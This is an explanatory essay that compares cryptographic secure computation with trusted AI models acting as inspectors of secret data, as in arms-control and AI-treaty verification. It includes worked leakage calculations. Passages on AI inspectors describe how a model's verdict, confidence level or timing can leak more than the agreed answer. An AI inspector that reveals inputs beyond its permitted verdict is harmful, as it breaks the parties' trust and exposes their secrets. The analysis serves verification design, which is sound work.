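# What secure computation reveals and what a trusted AI inspector reveals

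## The inspection problem and two ways to solve it

Secure computation is a branch of cryptography that lets people compute an answer from secret data without showing the data to one another. For example, two people can find out which of them earns more without revealing their salaries. These methods work when someone can write the question as an exact calculation. For looser questions, researchers have more recently proposed that the parties give their secret documents to an AI model they have all agreed to trust, which then reports only its conclusion. An AI inspector is an AI model that reads secret data from one or more parties and reports a conclusion to others. The conclusion it is allowed to report is called the verdict.

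Both secure computation and a trusted AI inspector reveal something about the secret data, because a verdict that carried no information about it would be useless. Leakage is whatever an observer can infer about the secret data from what a computation reveals. Cryptographers can state exactly what their protocols leak, but it is much less clear whether anyone can do the same for an AI inspector. This matters most when the parties are rivals, as in arms control.

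### What inspections expose

In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered the United States three on-site inspections a year to police a ban on nuclear tests, but the United States wanted seven. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so verifying the ban required on-site inspections, which inspectors could also use to spy. The treaty the two sides signed later that year did not cover underground tests. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) presents this history as a warning to people who now want verifiable limits on AI.

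Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, built a general theory on this difficulty. In their model, one state may secretly arm and another may monitor it. More openness makes the monitoring state more likely to catch a violation, and the transparency requirement is that there be enough openness to deter cheating. But more openness also reveals militarily useful facts. Inspectors who come to confirm that a base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. Past some maximum level of openness, the monitoring state does better by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the deal, so the security requirement is that openness not exceed that maximum. A deal that rests on inspections is possible only if the minimum openness needed to deter cheating is no higher than the maximum that security allows.

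In the model, if monitoring revealed only whether the states were complying, the upper limit would disappear, and the two states could always make a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat. This result explains why privacy tools attract so much interest here.

The historical cases Coe and Vaynman chose fit the mechanism. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections, because it believed the United States would use what the inspectors saw to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Britain resisted inspections between the world wars because it feared revealing its military weaknesses. The most successful arms limits of that period covered large warships, which rivals could track through espionage alone.

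Limits on AI training have the same problem. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule that the number of operations used to train a model must be below some number. Daley points out that a monitor checking such a rule might ask about a developer's chips, how they connect, how busy they are, the network traffic and the training workload itself. The answers would also show how fast a state can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are, which facilities do national-security work, and how a leading laboratory organises its most valuable process. Daley wants the compliance claim to be technically separable from the other information, a property he calls filterability. He regards it as conjecture whether anyone can achieve this against a hostile state.

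An invented example makes the problem exact enough to compare solutions. Developer A's largest training run has one of 16 sizes, numbered from 1 (smallest) to 16 (largest), and all 16 are equally likely to an outsider. A treaty limit lies between sizes 12 and 13. Rival B is allowed to learn only whether the run was "within the limit" or "over it". The agreed question is whatever the parties want answered, and F is that question treated as a function of the secret data. In this example, F gives "within the limit" for sizes 1 to 12 and "over it" for sizes 13 to 16.

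### The tools

The oldest solution is a trusted third party, someone all parties trust to see their secrets, compute correctly and say only what was agreed. A opens its records to a neutral accountant, who tells B one of the two phrases. But the accountant now knows the size. Harack (2026) writes in *AI Verification* that people remember what they see, whereas the parties can examine every byte of a program and establish that it keeps and sends nothing beyond what the job requires. Nuclear arms-control researchers have already built devices on this principle. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a draft design from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes one called CIVET. It runs on hardware simple enough to inspect, analyses detector readings from a warhead, and shows the inspectors only a go or no-go result.

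Secure multiparty computation (MPC) lets parties compute a function of their private inputs without a third party and without showing those inputs to anyone. In one version, called garbled circuits, the parties first write the function as a circuit of simple logic gates. One party encrypts the truth table of every gate and its own input, then sends them to the other. The receiver gets the keys that match its own input through oblivious transfer, which hides from the sender which keys the receiver took. The receiver then uses the keys to evaluate the encrypted gates and get an encrypted result, and the sender supplies the key to decrypt it.

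The circuit for the running example needs only a single AND gate. The sizes are written as four binary digits, from 0000 for size 1 to 1111 for size 16, and the run is over the limit exactly when the first two digits are both 1.

Since only A has a secret in this case, A could also use a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A would first publish a cryptographic commitment to the size, which hides the size but prevents A from changing it later, and then prove that the committed number is 12 or less. In the general form Cankaya gives, the prover claims to know a secret w such that a public computation C, run on a public input x and on w, yields the public output y. The verifier learns nothing about w beyond what x and y already imply.

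None of this shows that A sealed the true size in the envelope, so something else has to link the number to the machines. In Cankaya's design, monitors on the data centre's network send B short digital fingerprints (hashes) of the traffic. The parties can later check the records A produces against these hashes. An AI inspector also needs such a link, because it can judge only the records it receives.

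A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a sealed area of a processor that hides the data inside it and can attest which program it runs. To do this, the chip computes a hash of the program and signs it, along with a fresh random number from the verifier, using a key locked in the hardware (Duddu and He, 2026, *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*). The random number stops anyone from passing off an old attestation as new. Everyone involved has to trust the maker of the chip. The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic have demonstrated the general approach, with code that the participants could inspect and then run on private data from several organisations. Harack thinks such hardware is probably good enough for commercial models, but that it could be foolhardy to rely on it if the United States or China tried hard to break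 in. Cankaya expects rival states to distrust commercial suppliers altogether. In his design, each side brings its own processors, and a result leaves the room only when they agree.

The remaining tool is the language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. It is a program with a very large number of adjustable values, which its developers set by training it, first on huge amounts of text and then on examples or ratings of good answers. These values stay fixed in ordinary use. The model receives a context, which is all the text it is given, including a prompt with instructions and any accompanying documents. It writes its answer a word or part of a word at a time, and everything in the context can affect each choice. The instructions and the secrets are therefore in the same text, and nothing in the basic mechanism stops a secret from affecting the wording of the answer. Whether the model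 follows an instruction such as "reply only yes or no" depends on its training, not on a line of code that someone could check.

### Trusted Capable Model Environments

Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* that such a model could nevertheless serve as the trusted third party, in an arrangement they call a Trusted Capable Model Environment. The parties agree on a model, a prompt, and constraints on the input and output. In the classic puzzle, two millionaires want to know which of them is richer. They could use Google's Gemma, prompted to say "first" if the first number is bigger and "second" otherwise. The inputs would have to be 32-bit integers, and the only allowed outputs would be those two words. Each millionaire submits a number, and the environment runs the model and returns the answer.

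Shumailov and colleagues state the aim in the terms of MPC. Parties with private data x₁, …, xₙ want to compute y = F(x₁, …, xₙ) correctly, without any party learning any information about another's data. No method can literally meet this privacy condition, since the output "within the limit" already rules out four of A's 16 possible sizes. The formal definition in cryptography therefore allows for what the output itself reveals.

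The environment needs three properties. First, it must be stateless, meaning the model keeps nothing from the data it handles, so no secret can surface in a later session and no party is treated differently because of past dealings. Second, it needs explicit information flow control, which means data enters and leaves the model by a fixed, agreed route and users can verify that the right model, prompt and constraints are in force. Third, the model must be trustworthy and capable of the task. As a thought experiment, the paper describes an open model built directly into a chip. The parties X-ray the chip to compare it with its blueprints, keep it in a metal cage that blocks radio signals, wipe its memory by cutting the power, and let it output only a number from 1 to 10.

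Real hardware in early 2025 fell well short of that. According to the paper, the secure modes of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips neither kept data in the chip's memory confidential nor guaranteed statelessness, so operators had to isolate the machines and switch them off and on again.

One of the paper's examples is close to a treaty inspection. A regulator wants to know whether a business keeps its data protection promises, such as storing no passwords unencrypted, and the business wants to protect its trade secrets. The two agree on a model and a fixed prompt that tells it to output YES only if the storage of private user data would endanger customers after a break-in. The model can read the code and see how the system accesses the database, but it cannot change anything. It can output only YES or NO, and both sides get a notification if the answer is YES. They use a language model because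 no one could turn "would endanger customers" into a circuit of logic gates. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) applies the idea to AI treaties, with an AI that screens the code, experiment logs and research documents of high-risk organisations and might report only findings about compliance.

The methods require the parties to trust quite different things. Under MPC, they rely on mathematical assumptions or on some of the participants not colluding. With a zero-knowledge proof, they rely on false statements failing verification (soundness) and on the proof revealing nothing beyond the truth of the statement. Both methods need more computation as the circuit grows. Under the proposal by Shumailov and colleagues, the parties rely on a model being capable and behaving well, and the computation needed is that of running the model. Cryptography is therefore the better choice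 for small, well-defined calculations, and Shumailov and colleagues concede that the millionaires' puzzle is an unlikely use for their method.

The same is true of the running example once it has been reduced to one AND gate. An inspector would be useful earlier, for working out from logs and code how large the run was, or whether several smaller jobs at different sites were really one. The parties could in principle run the language model itself under MPC or a similar technique, but Duddu and He cite reported times of hundreds of seconds per token, the word or piece of a word that a model writes at each step.

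In *AIs as Trusted Third Parties*, Schneier suggests that the parties could come to trust a model by each testing it in their own laboratory as often as they like. In March 2025 he called the idea "still mostly science fiction", but by September 2026 Duddu and He had built and evaluated a prototype. Shumailov and colleagues point out that anyone who can examine a model freely can also use it to practise attacks. Yet in practice, full attestation in a TEE requires a model whose inner values are known. Shumailov and colleagues describe their proposal's guarantees as "more heuristic and thus weaker" than those of cryptography, and they think the imprecision of human language will to some extent keep them that way.

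### Where the secret can get out

How an inspector is run can leak information. An intruder might read the processor's memory, or data from one session might survive into the next. Side channels, which are unintended signals such as response time, response length, power use or a refusal, can also leak information. If larger training runs leave longer logs, and the model takes longer to read them, B could estimate a run's size by timing the inspection, even if the verdict were flawless. Secure hardware, isolation and fixed response times help defend against these leaks.

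Even the permitted answer leaks information, since B learns from "over it" that the size is 13, 14, 15 or 16. No technique, including MPC, can prevent this, because it is what the parties agreed to release. They can only choose the question carefully and limit how often anyone asks it. Daley warns that a series of harmless-looking reports may reveal the rhythm of a laboratory's experiments, and that a rival can combine the reports with satellite images and data on power consumption and hiring.

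Excess leakage is what the inspector's output reveals beyond the correct answer to the agreed question. For example, "Within the limit, but only just" would point B to size 12. Sealed hardware doesn't prevent this because, as Duddu and He stress, a model inside a TEE can still reveal its inputs in its output. Even sensible-looking reports can leak in this way. The sample finding in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* reads "this code implements a novel training algorithm, thus constituting restricted research", and knowing about the algorithm would be useful to a competitor. Cankaya describes an inspector that Hausenloy and Li built from Anthropic's model Claude. It reads measurements of a computer's power use, memory and temperature, judges whether the machine is training a model or only running one, and returns its verdict with a confidence level and the signals behind it.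 An accurate confidence level would tend to be lowest in borderline cases, so in the running example it could help B tell size 12 from size 2.

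## What it means to reveal nothing but the output

A definition of security has to cover only what B learns from the protocol's messages, excluding what B learns from the permitted output or already knew. Cryptographers do this with a comparison, which *How To Simulate It* (Lindell, 2017) introduces using encryption. One person sees the encrypted text of a message, and another sees only the message's length. The encryption is secure if the first person has no noticeably better chance than the second of working out any fact about the message. If both already know that the message is in English, that knowledge gives neither an advantage over the other.

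### The real protocol and the ideal one

Cryptographers compare a real protocol for joint computation with an ideal functionality, an imagined trusted party. Each participant privately gives this party its input, and the party computes the agreed function F and returns only the output due to each participant. This arrangement is secure by definition because no participant sees anything else. In the real protocol, the participants exchange messages with each other instead of using a trusted party.

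The adversary is whoever controls one or more participants and wants to learn more than the output. The adversary's view consists of those participants' inputs, the random numbers they drew, and every message they received.

A simulator is a program that gets only the adversary's own input and permitted output, and from these has to produce a fake view. Suppose A's input is x, B's input is y, and B is to learn F(x, y). The protocol keeps A's input private if there is an efficient simulator S such that, for all x and y,

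S(y, F(x, y)) ≈ B's view when the inputs are x and y

where ≈ means that nobody can tell the two apart.

If such a simulator exists, B learns nothing from the view that it couldn't work out from its own input and output. Suppose B had a method for working out something extra from the messages, such as whether A's number is odd. B could run the simulator on its own input and output and apply the same method to the fake view. If the method did noticeably worse on fake views than on real ones, B could use it to tell them apart, which is impossible by assumption. So the method must work just as well on a fake view, which B can make without any help from A. This holds even if B never runs the simulator.

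Two secrets with the same output must therefore produce views that look the same to B, because the simulator receives the same information in both cases. In the running example, sizes 2 and 12 both give "within the limit". If some message in the protocol tended to look different for size 12, no simulator could imitate it correctly for both sizes, and the protocol would fail the definition.

Cryptographers use three strengths of ≈. Under perfect indistinguishability, the real and fake views have exactly the same probabilities. Under statistical indistinguishability, the probabilities may differ slightly, but the sum of the differences over all possible views must be negligible. Every protocol has a security parameter n, such as the length of its keys, and a quantity is negligible if, for every fixed power k, it is smaller than 1/nᵏ once n is large enough. For example, 2⁻ⁿ is negligible, but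 1/n¹⁰ is not.

Under computational indistinguishability, the two sets of probabilities may be very different, but no efficient program can detect it. For every efficient test D that outputs 0 or 1, the difference

|Pr[D(real view) = 1] − Pr[D(fake view) = 1]|

must be negligible. Practical encryption usually offers only this. A simulator that doesn't know a message can encrypt a string of zeros of the right length, and the result passes every efficient test even though it is an encryption of the wrong thing. Perfect and statistical security hold however powerful the adversary's computers are. Computational security lasts only as long as some mathematical problem stays hard to solve.

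### Adding three numbers

Three developers, P, Q and R, want to know how many thousand chips they own altogether without any of them disclosing its own number. P has 20, Q has 35 and R has 12. They know the total is below 100, so they do all their arithmetic modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits.

They use additive secret sharing. Each developer splits its number into three shares by drawing two at random from 0 to 99 and choosing the third so that the three add up to the number. It keeps one share and sends one to each of the other developers over a private channel. Each developer then adds up the three shares it holds and announces the subtotal.

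| | Held by P | Held by Q | Held by R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of P's 20 | 71 | 64 | 85 |
| Shares of Q's 35 | 48 | 9 | 78 |
| Shares of R's 12 | 5 | 93 | 14 |
| Announced subtotal | 24 | 66 | 77 |

The subtotals add up to 167, so the answer is 67, which is indeed 20 + 35 + 12.

P's view consists of its own number and shares, the 48 and the 5 it received, and the announced subtotals 66 and 77. The simulator for P knows only P's number, 20, and the answer, 67. It works as follows:

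1. Split 20 into three random shares, just as P would.
2. Draw two random numbers to stand for the shares that P receives from Q and R.
3. Add up P's subtotal.
4. Draw a random number as Q's subtotal.
5. Choose R's subtotal so that the three subtotals add up to 67.

In a real run, the two shares P receives are also random. Q's subtotal includes a share of Q's own number that P never sees. This hidden share is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 99, so Q's subtotal is too. R's subtotal is then whatever number gives the correct total. The fake view therefore has exactly the same probabilities as the real one, and the protocol is perfectly private. P knows that the others have 47 between them, but the split might be 35 and 12, 30 and 17, or any other. For each split, exactly 100 combinations of hidden shares would have given P the same numbers.

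If P and Q pool what they know, they can subtract 20 and 35 from 67 and learn that R has 12. The protocol still meets the definition, because a simulator given their two numbers and the total can do the same subtraction and then carry out R's part of the protocol as specified. P and Q could also work out R's number if a trusted party computed the total, because the total and their own numbers determine it.

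The argument assumes that all three developers follow the instructions, even if they study every message afterwards. Cryptographers call such participants semi-honest. But suppose R waits until the others have announced 24 and 66, and then announces 0 instead of 77. P and Q now believe that the total is 90, and only R can work out that it is 67. With a trusted party, R could still have lied about its own number, but only before learning anything, so it couldn't have steered the total to 90.

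### When participants cheat

A malicious adversary may send anything, so the ideal version has to allow the behavior that nobody can prevent. In Lindell's two-party version, the cheating party may send the trusted party any input it likes, or refuse to take part. The trusted party computes the function on that input and gives the cheating party its result. The cheating party then decides whether the honest party gets its own result or only a notice that the run has stopped. A protocol is secure if, for every efficient adversary in the real protocol, there is a simulator that can produce the same results in this ideal version.

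Simulation is harder here because the adversary may ignore the input it started with. The simulator has to work out from the adversary's behaviour which input it is in effect using, and send that input to the trusted party. The comparison also covers the honest party's output, so it tests whether the answer is correct as well as whether the secret stays private.

Lindell gives an example of why the comparison has to include both outputs. Two parties want to draw random samples from their combined data, and neither should know anything about the other's sample. A faulty protocol gives them both the same sample. Each party's view looks fine by itself because it contains one random sample. The fault appears only when someone compares the two outputs.

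A protocol that is secure against semi-honest participants can be useless against a malicious one. Lindell shows this with a standard protocol for oblivious transfer, the step in garbled circuits in which the receiver gets one of the sender's two messages. The receiver sends two scrambled values and is supposed to know the unscrambled form of only one. A malicious receiver can instead scramble two numbers it knows and get both messages, and the sender cannot detect this.

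### Proving that a graph has a three-colouring

A graph is a set of points with lines, called edges, between some of them. A three-colouring gives every point one of three colours so that no edge has the same colour at both ends. It is easy to check a colouring but, as far as anyone knows, it can be extremely hard to find one for a large graph. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* (1991), showed how A can convince B that a graph has a three-colouring without showing B the colouring. They first describe the method with locked boxes. Each round goes like this:

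1. A swaps the three colours at random, so that all the red points might become blue, for example. A then puts the colour of each point in a separate locked box and gives B the boxes without the keys.
2. B picks an edge at random.
3. A gives B the keys to the two boxes at the ends of that edge.
4. B opens them and rejects the proof unless they contain two different colours.

For a graph with m edges, they repeat this m² times. With 20 edges, that is 400 rounds.

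If the graph has no three-colouring, at least one edge must be wrong whatever A puts in the boxes. B has at least a 1/20 chance of picking a wrong edge, so A survives each round with probability at most 0.95. The chance of surviving all 400 rounds is at most 0.95⁴⁰⁰, or about 1.2 in a billion. In general, for a graph with m edges and m² rounds, the chance is below e⁻ᵐ.

Because of the random swap in each round, B sees only two different colours picked at random, unrelated to the colours from other rounds. Without the swap, B could ask for a different edge each time and would have the whole colouring after 20 rounds. The protocol with the swap seems to reveal nothing, but Lindell stresses that this intuition isn't a proof, and that the proof requires a simulator.

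The simulator must produce what B would see without having a colouring, but it can run B's strategy as a program. At the start of each round, it guesses which edge B will ask for by picking one at random. It puts two different random colours in the boxes at the ends of that edge and zeros in all the others. If B asks for that edge, the simulator opens the two boxes and goes on to the next round. If B asks for another edge, the simulator returns B to its state at the start of the round and guesses again. Lindell compares this to restoring a saved snapshot of a virtual machine, which cannot detect that it has run before.

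B can't see into the locked boxes, so its choice can't depend on the simulator's guess, and each guess is right with probability 1/20. The simulator needs about 20 attempts per round on average, or about 8,000 for the whole proof. It discards the failed attempts. The final record contains 400 rounds, each with a set of boxes and two different random colours, exactly as in a real proof, so B could have made it without A.

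The simulator can produce a convincing record without knowing a colouring only because it can rewind B. A cheating A can't do the same, because in a real proof A has to answer B's first request. B can't use a recording of the proof to convince anyone else, because B could have made the recording alone.

In the digital version, A uses cryptographic commitments instead of boxes. The real and fake records then differ, because the unopened commitments contain colours in the real record and zeros in the fake one. The records are only computationally indistinguishable, and only if nobody can see into a commitment without the key, so the proof's security depends on the security of the commitments. If B could see into them, it might look for the two points that aren't zero and always ask for some other edge, and the simulator would never finish.

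The rounds must also run one after another. If A sent all 400 sets of boxes at once and B replied with 400 edges, this kind of simulator would have to guess all the edges correctly together, with a chance of 1 in 20⁴⁰⁰. Lindell reports that, for this parallel version, no simulator can work against a malicious verifier if the simulator treats the verifier as a black box, only sending it messages and reading its replies.

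Graph colouring matters because the problem is NP-complete, so anyone can translate a statement with an efficiently checkable proof into a graph that has a three-colouring exactly when the statement is true. One such statement is that the number in A's commitment is 12 or less. In practice, simple claims like this have much more efficient proofs.

### The main results and their assumptions

*Protocols for Secure Computations* (Yao, 1982) introduced the general problem with the millionaires' puzzle. In its example, Alice has i million and Bob has j million, where i and j are each from 1 to 10. Alice has a public scrambling function that only she can reverse.

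Bob picks a random number x, scrambles it to get k, and sends Alice k − j + 1. Alice unscrambles ten consecutive numbers, starting with the one Bob sent. The result in place j is x, but all ten look random to her, so she can't tell which one it is. She picks a random prime, divides each result by it, and keeps only the remainders. If any two remainders are too close together, she tries another prime. She then adds 1 to every remainder after place i and sends Bob the ten numbers and the prime. Bob looks only at place j. If the number there is the remainder of x, then j is no greater than i, so Alice is at least as rich as he is. If it is 1 higher, he is richer. He can't tell whether Alice changed the other nine, because he doesn't know what they were. Finally, he tells her the answer.

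Yao also defined privacy, but without a simulator. He assumed that all pairs of inputs were initially equally likely. After the protocol, Alice should find all values of j that fit the answer almost equally likely, and further calculation should almost never help her guess j any better.

He proved that such a protocol exists for every function, and that it needs communication proportional to the size of the circuit that computes the function. He also proved that most functions of two n-bit inputs need more than 2^(n/2) bits of communication, which is too many to be practical. These results assume that each participant draws an idealised one-way function, easy to compute but hard to reverse, at random from all the possible ones. In 1986, Yao extended secure two-party computation to any feasible calculation, according to a history of the field on the website of the Swiss university EPFL.

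Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced zero-knowledge proofs. Their definition, which the three-colouring proof satisfies, requires an efficient simulator for every efficient strategy the verifier might use. Before the three-colouring proof, cryptographers had zero-knowledge proofs only for certain statements in number theory. Goldreich and colleagues extended them to every statement with an efficiently checkable proof, assuming that secure encryption exists. They needed no assumption for some problems, such as whether two graphs are the same apart from the names of their points. The simulator for that proof is perfect.

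In 1987, Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson proved what they called a completeness theorem in *How to Play any Mental Game*. They gave an efficient procedure that turns a description of any game with secret information, for any number of players, into a protocol for playing it. According to their web summary, *How to Solve any Multi-Party Protocol Problem*, the result assumes that trapdoor permutations exist. These are one-way functions that the holder of a secret key can reverse. If most of the players are honest, the dishonest minority can learn no more than its own inputs and the output already imply. If half or more are dishonest, the protocol still protects the secrets, but the cheaters can stop it before the honest players get their answer.

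Zero-knowledge proofs make this possible against malicious players. The designer starts with a protocol for semi-honest participants and makes everyone prove, with each message, that they computed it correctly from the inputs they committed to. In the example above, R could no longer announce 0, because it would have to prove a false statement. The proof reveals only that the message was computed correctly, so R's number stays secret.

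By the late 1980s, two other groups had shown how to compute any function when the participants have secure channels between them. The three-developer sum is a small example of this. It needs private channels for sending the shares, but it doesn't depend on any limit on P's computing power.

A general definition of secure computation took longer than the protocols. Four years after the completeness theorem, Micali and Rogaway (1991), in *Secure Computation*, set out to define what it means for a network of players to compute a function securely. The definition in Lindell's tutorial still covers only protocols that run alone or one after another. On a real network, many protocols run at once, and an adversary could use messages from one in another.

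*A unified framework for analyzing security of protocols* (Canetti, 2000), later known as *Universally Composable Security*, dealt with this by adding an environment to the comparison. The environment is a program that stands for everything else going on in the system. It chooses the participants' inputs, reads their outputs, communicates with the adversary throughout, and tries to distinguish the real protocol from the ideal one. If no efficient environment can distinguish them, the protocol remains secure in any combination with others, even when they all run at once.

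This guarantee is harder to achieve because the simulator can't rewind an environment outside its control, so the trick from the three-colouring proof no longer works. *Universally Composable Commitments*, by Canetti and Fischlin, shows that two parties can't even make a commitment that meets this standard without some trusted setup. *Universally Composable Two-Party and Multi-Party Secure Computation*, by Canetti, Lindell and colleagues (2002), shows that one kind of setup, a common reference string, is enough for general secure computation under standard assumptions. Everyone receives the same string and trusts that its maker generated it properly. In the proof, the simulator makes the string itself and can keep a secret key that fits it, which gives it an advantage over the real participants without any rewinding. Two rival states that wanted this level of security would first have to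 agree on where the string comes from.

### Leakage listed in the definition

Some leakage is almost impossible to avoid, and message length is the usual example. An encrypted 400-page file is longer than an encrypted four-page file unless the sender pads the shorter one. Lindell's definition of secure encryption therefore gives the length even to the person who doesn't see the encrypted text. His definition of secure computation likewise assumes that both parties know the input lengths.

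The general method is to write the extra leakage into the ideal functionality. Suppose A submits records x, and B is to learn F(x). If the protocol also reveals further information L(x), such as the length of the records, the trusted party in the ideal version gives B both F(x) and L(x). The simulator also gets both and must produce a convincing view from them. If it can, the protocol leaks at most F(x) and L(x). Stopping a run early is treated similarly, as a permitted attack stated openly in the description of the ideal functionality.

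A leak can still be harmful when it is listed. B might estimate the size of A's run from the length of its logs, and the security proof would still be valid. A could remove the length from the list by padding every set of logs to the same maximum, but the protocol would then have to process that maximum every time. The list could even include all of A's records, in which case a protocol where A simply sends them to B would satisfy the definition. Anyone relying on a security proof therefore needs to read the description of the ideal functionality as well.

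### What the definition does not promise

A secure protocol does not stop anyone from lying about their input. Yao pointed out that no protocol can prevent Alice from behaving as if she had a different amount of money. In the sum, R could enter 2 instead of 12, and the protocol would work perfectly but give everyone a total of 57. A trusted party would have the same problem. The separate link to the machines is needed to catch such a lie.

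The definition also doesn't require the parties to choose a sensible function. If they agree on one that returns A's entire training log, a secure protocol will deliver the log to B and reveal nothing more.

Secure computation also doesn't guarantee that everyone gets an answer. Without an honest majority, it is in general impossible to ensure that both sides receive their results, so Lindell's ideal version lets the cheating party take its own result and then stop the run. An inspection between two rivals has no honest majority if either one cheats. A state that received an unwelcome verdict first could keep the other from receiving it. The other state would know that the run had stopped, but it would have to decide what that meant.

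Finally, the proof covers only what is in the view, which normally means inputs, random numbers and messages. It does not cover when the messages arrived or how much power the computer used. Goldreich and colleagues note that in their model, neither side can tell from a delay how many steps the other side's computer took. They accept that this may be possible in practice, and say that an easy change to the definition would deal with it. The change would count arrival times as part of the view, so the simulator would have to reproduce them too. The protocol would then have to keep its timing from depending on the secret, for example by sending every message at a fixed time. Power use and radio signals would need the same treatment, and the proof would still not cover any side channel left out of the view.

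## How much an allowed output can reveal

Two colleagues run a secure protocol to find their average salary. One earns $60,000 and the average is $70,000, so that person can work out that the other earns $80,000, and the other can work out the $60,000 in the same way. The protocol is still secure by the simulator definition, as the chip count was when developers P and Q pooled their numbers and worked out R's. Baccarini, Blanton and Zou (2022), in *Understanding Information Disclosure from Secure Computation Output*, give this average as an example of a trivially invertible function, meaning that a participant can work back from the output to someone else's input.

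Measuring how much an agreed output reveals requires a different theory, called quantitative information flow. It models a computation as a channel that takes in a secret and produces an observable output.

### Measuring leakage in bits

The observer starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible value of the secret. After seeing the output, the observer updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule to get the posterior. Leakage is the drop in uncertainty from the prior to the posterior.

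The most familiar measure of uncertainty is Shannon entropy,

H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

where the sum runs over all possible values x of the secret. When N values are equally likely, this comes to log₂ N bits. In the running example, B starts with 16 equally likely sizes for A's training run, so its uncertainty is 4 bits.

| Verdict | Probability | Sizes still possible | Uncertainty left | Shannon leakage |
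|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Within the limit" | 3/4 | 12 | 3.585 bits | 0.415 bits |
| "Over it" | 1/4 | 4 | 2 bits | 2 bits |

The average leakage is ¾ × 0.415 + ¼ × 2, or about 0.811 bits.

The average leakage can be small even when one of the possible answers fully reveals the private input. If the limit lay between sizes 15 and 16, the average leakage would be only 0.337 bits, but B would learn from the answer "over it" that the size was 16.

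Smith (2009), in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, raised a related objection. He argued that Shannon leakage doesn't give a good bound on the risk that an attacker guesses the secret correctly in one try. Suppose the secret is a 64-bit number and all values are equally likely. One program outputs the whole number if it is divisible by 8, and otherwise outputs 1. A second program always outputs the last nine bits. The average Shannon leakage is about 8.17 bits for the first program and 9 bits for the second, so the second looks slightly worse by this measure. But an attacker has about a 1 in 8 chance of guessing the secret after seeing the first program's output, and only a 1 in 2⁵⁵ chance after seeing the second's.

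Min-entropy leakage, which Smith proposed instead, measures the gain in the chance of one correct guess. Let V be the attacker's chance of being right when it guesses the likeliest value. Then

min-entropy leakage = log₂(V after the output / V before the output)

where V after the output is an average over all the possible outputs. The nine-bit program leaks 9 bits by this measure, and the program that sometimes outputs everything leaks 61.

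In the running example, B's chance of guessing the size is 1/16 before the verdict. It rises to 1/12 if the verdict is "within the limit" and to 1/4 if it is "over it", so the average is ¾ × 1/12 + ¼ × 1/4 = 1/8. The verdict doubles B's chance on average, so the min-entropy leakage is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. This figure is also an average, and it would still be 1 bit if the limit lay between sizes 15 and 16.

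Averages help parties decide in advance whether to allow a question. Once B has received an answer, A will want to know how much that answer revealed. A can subtract B's uncertainty after the answer from its uncertainty before, as in the last column of the table, but Soares, Alvim and Fernandes (2025) explain in *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow* how this can mislead when the prior is uneven. Suppose B is nearly sure that A's run is small, giving size 1 a probability of 7/8 and sizes 13 and 14 a probability of 1/16 each. If the verdict is "over it", B learns that the size is 13 or 14, but its entropy rises from 0.67 bits to 1 bit, so the subtraction gives a leakage of −0.33 bits.

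Soares and colleagues trace the error to using the prior both to describe what B believed and to judge how accurate that belief was. The prior is no longer a good standard for accuracy, so their measure tests both the old and the new belief against the updated probabilities. B's old guess, size 1, now has no chance of being right, and its new guess has a one in two chance, so the measure shows a gain.

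The leakage also depends on what B knew at the start. If B already knew from satellite images that the size was 12 or 13, either verdict would reveal it exactly, even with the same question and protocol.

### When B can choose the questions

So far B has asked one question, with a limit fixed by treaty. If B can choose a new limit each time, four answers are enough to identify the true size among the 16 possibilities. Suppose it is 11.

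| B's question | Answer | Sizes still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Is the size above 8? | Yes | 9 to 16 |
| Is it above 12? | No | 9 to 12 |
| Is it above 10? | Yes | 11 and 12 |
| Is it above 11? | No | 11 |

Each answer halves the possibilities and reveals 1 bit, so the four together reveal all 4 bits. B needs to see each answer before choosing the next question. If it had to name four limits in advance, they would divide the 16 sizes into only five groups. It would need 15 limits to be certain of finding the exact size. *Quantitative Information Flow under Generic Leakage Functions and Adaptive Adversaries* gives a general method for finding an attacker's best strategy when each question can depend on earlier answers. It uses backward induction, which means working out the best last question for every possible history of questions and answers, then the best question before that, and so on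 back to the first.

In many secure computations, B can choose the limit without telling A, because it is B's private input. *Knowledge-Oriented Secure Multiparty Computation* (Mardziel, Hicks and colleagues, 2012) gives an example in which A and B each have a number from 1 to 10 and compute whether A's is less than or equal to B's. If B's number is 5, either answer leaves five possibilities for A's. But if B's number is 1 and the answer is yes, A's must also be 1. Two questions that are acceptable separately can also reveal too much together. If B's number is 5 and the parties also compute whether A's is greater than or equal to B's, B learns from two yeses that A's number is 5.

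### Averages over larger groups

The Boston studies of the gender pay gap, which began in 2015, used secure computation to compare salaries. Their designers knew that an average over two people protects neither of them, and recommended at least five contributors. Baccarini and colleagues set out to calculate how much protection a larger group gives.

They divided the participants into attackers, who share what they know; a target, whose salary the attackers want to learn; and spectators, who are everyone else. The attackers can subtract their own salaries from the total. The researchers used this to prove that the attackers gain nothing by changing the numbers they enter, and that the target's protection depends on the number of spectators. They then modelled salaries with uniform, Poisson, normal and log-normal distributions, taking the log-normal parameters from real salary data. For each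 distribution, they compared the entropy of the target's salary before and after the attackers learned the average.

If salaries follow a normal distribution and there are n spectators, the target loses

½ log₂((n + 1)/n) bits

however widely the salaries vary. This is 0.5 bits with one spectator, about 0.13 with five and about 0.03 with 24. In the log-normal model, where the target starts with roughly 3 bits of entropy, five spectators keep the loss below 5% and 24 keep it below 1%. The other distributions gave the same two numbers of spectators when the starting entropy was about the same.

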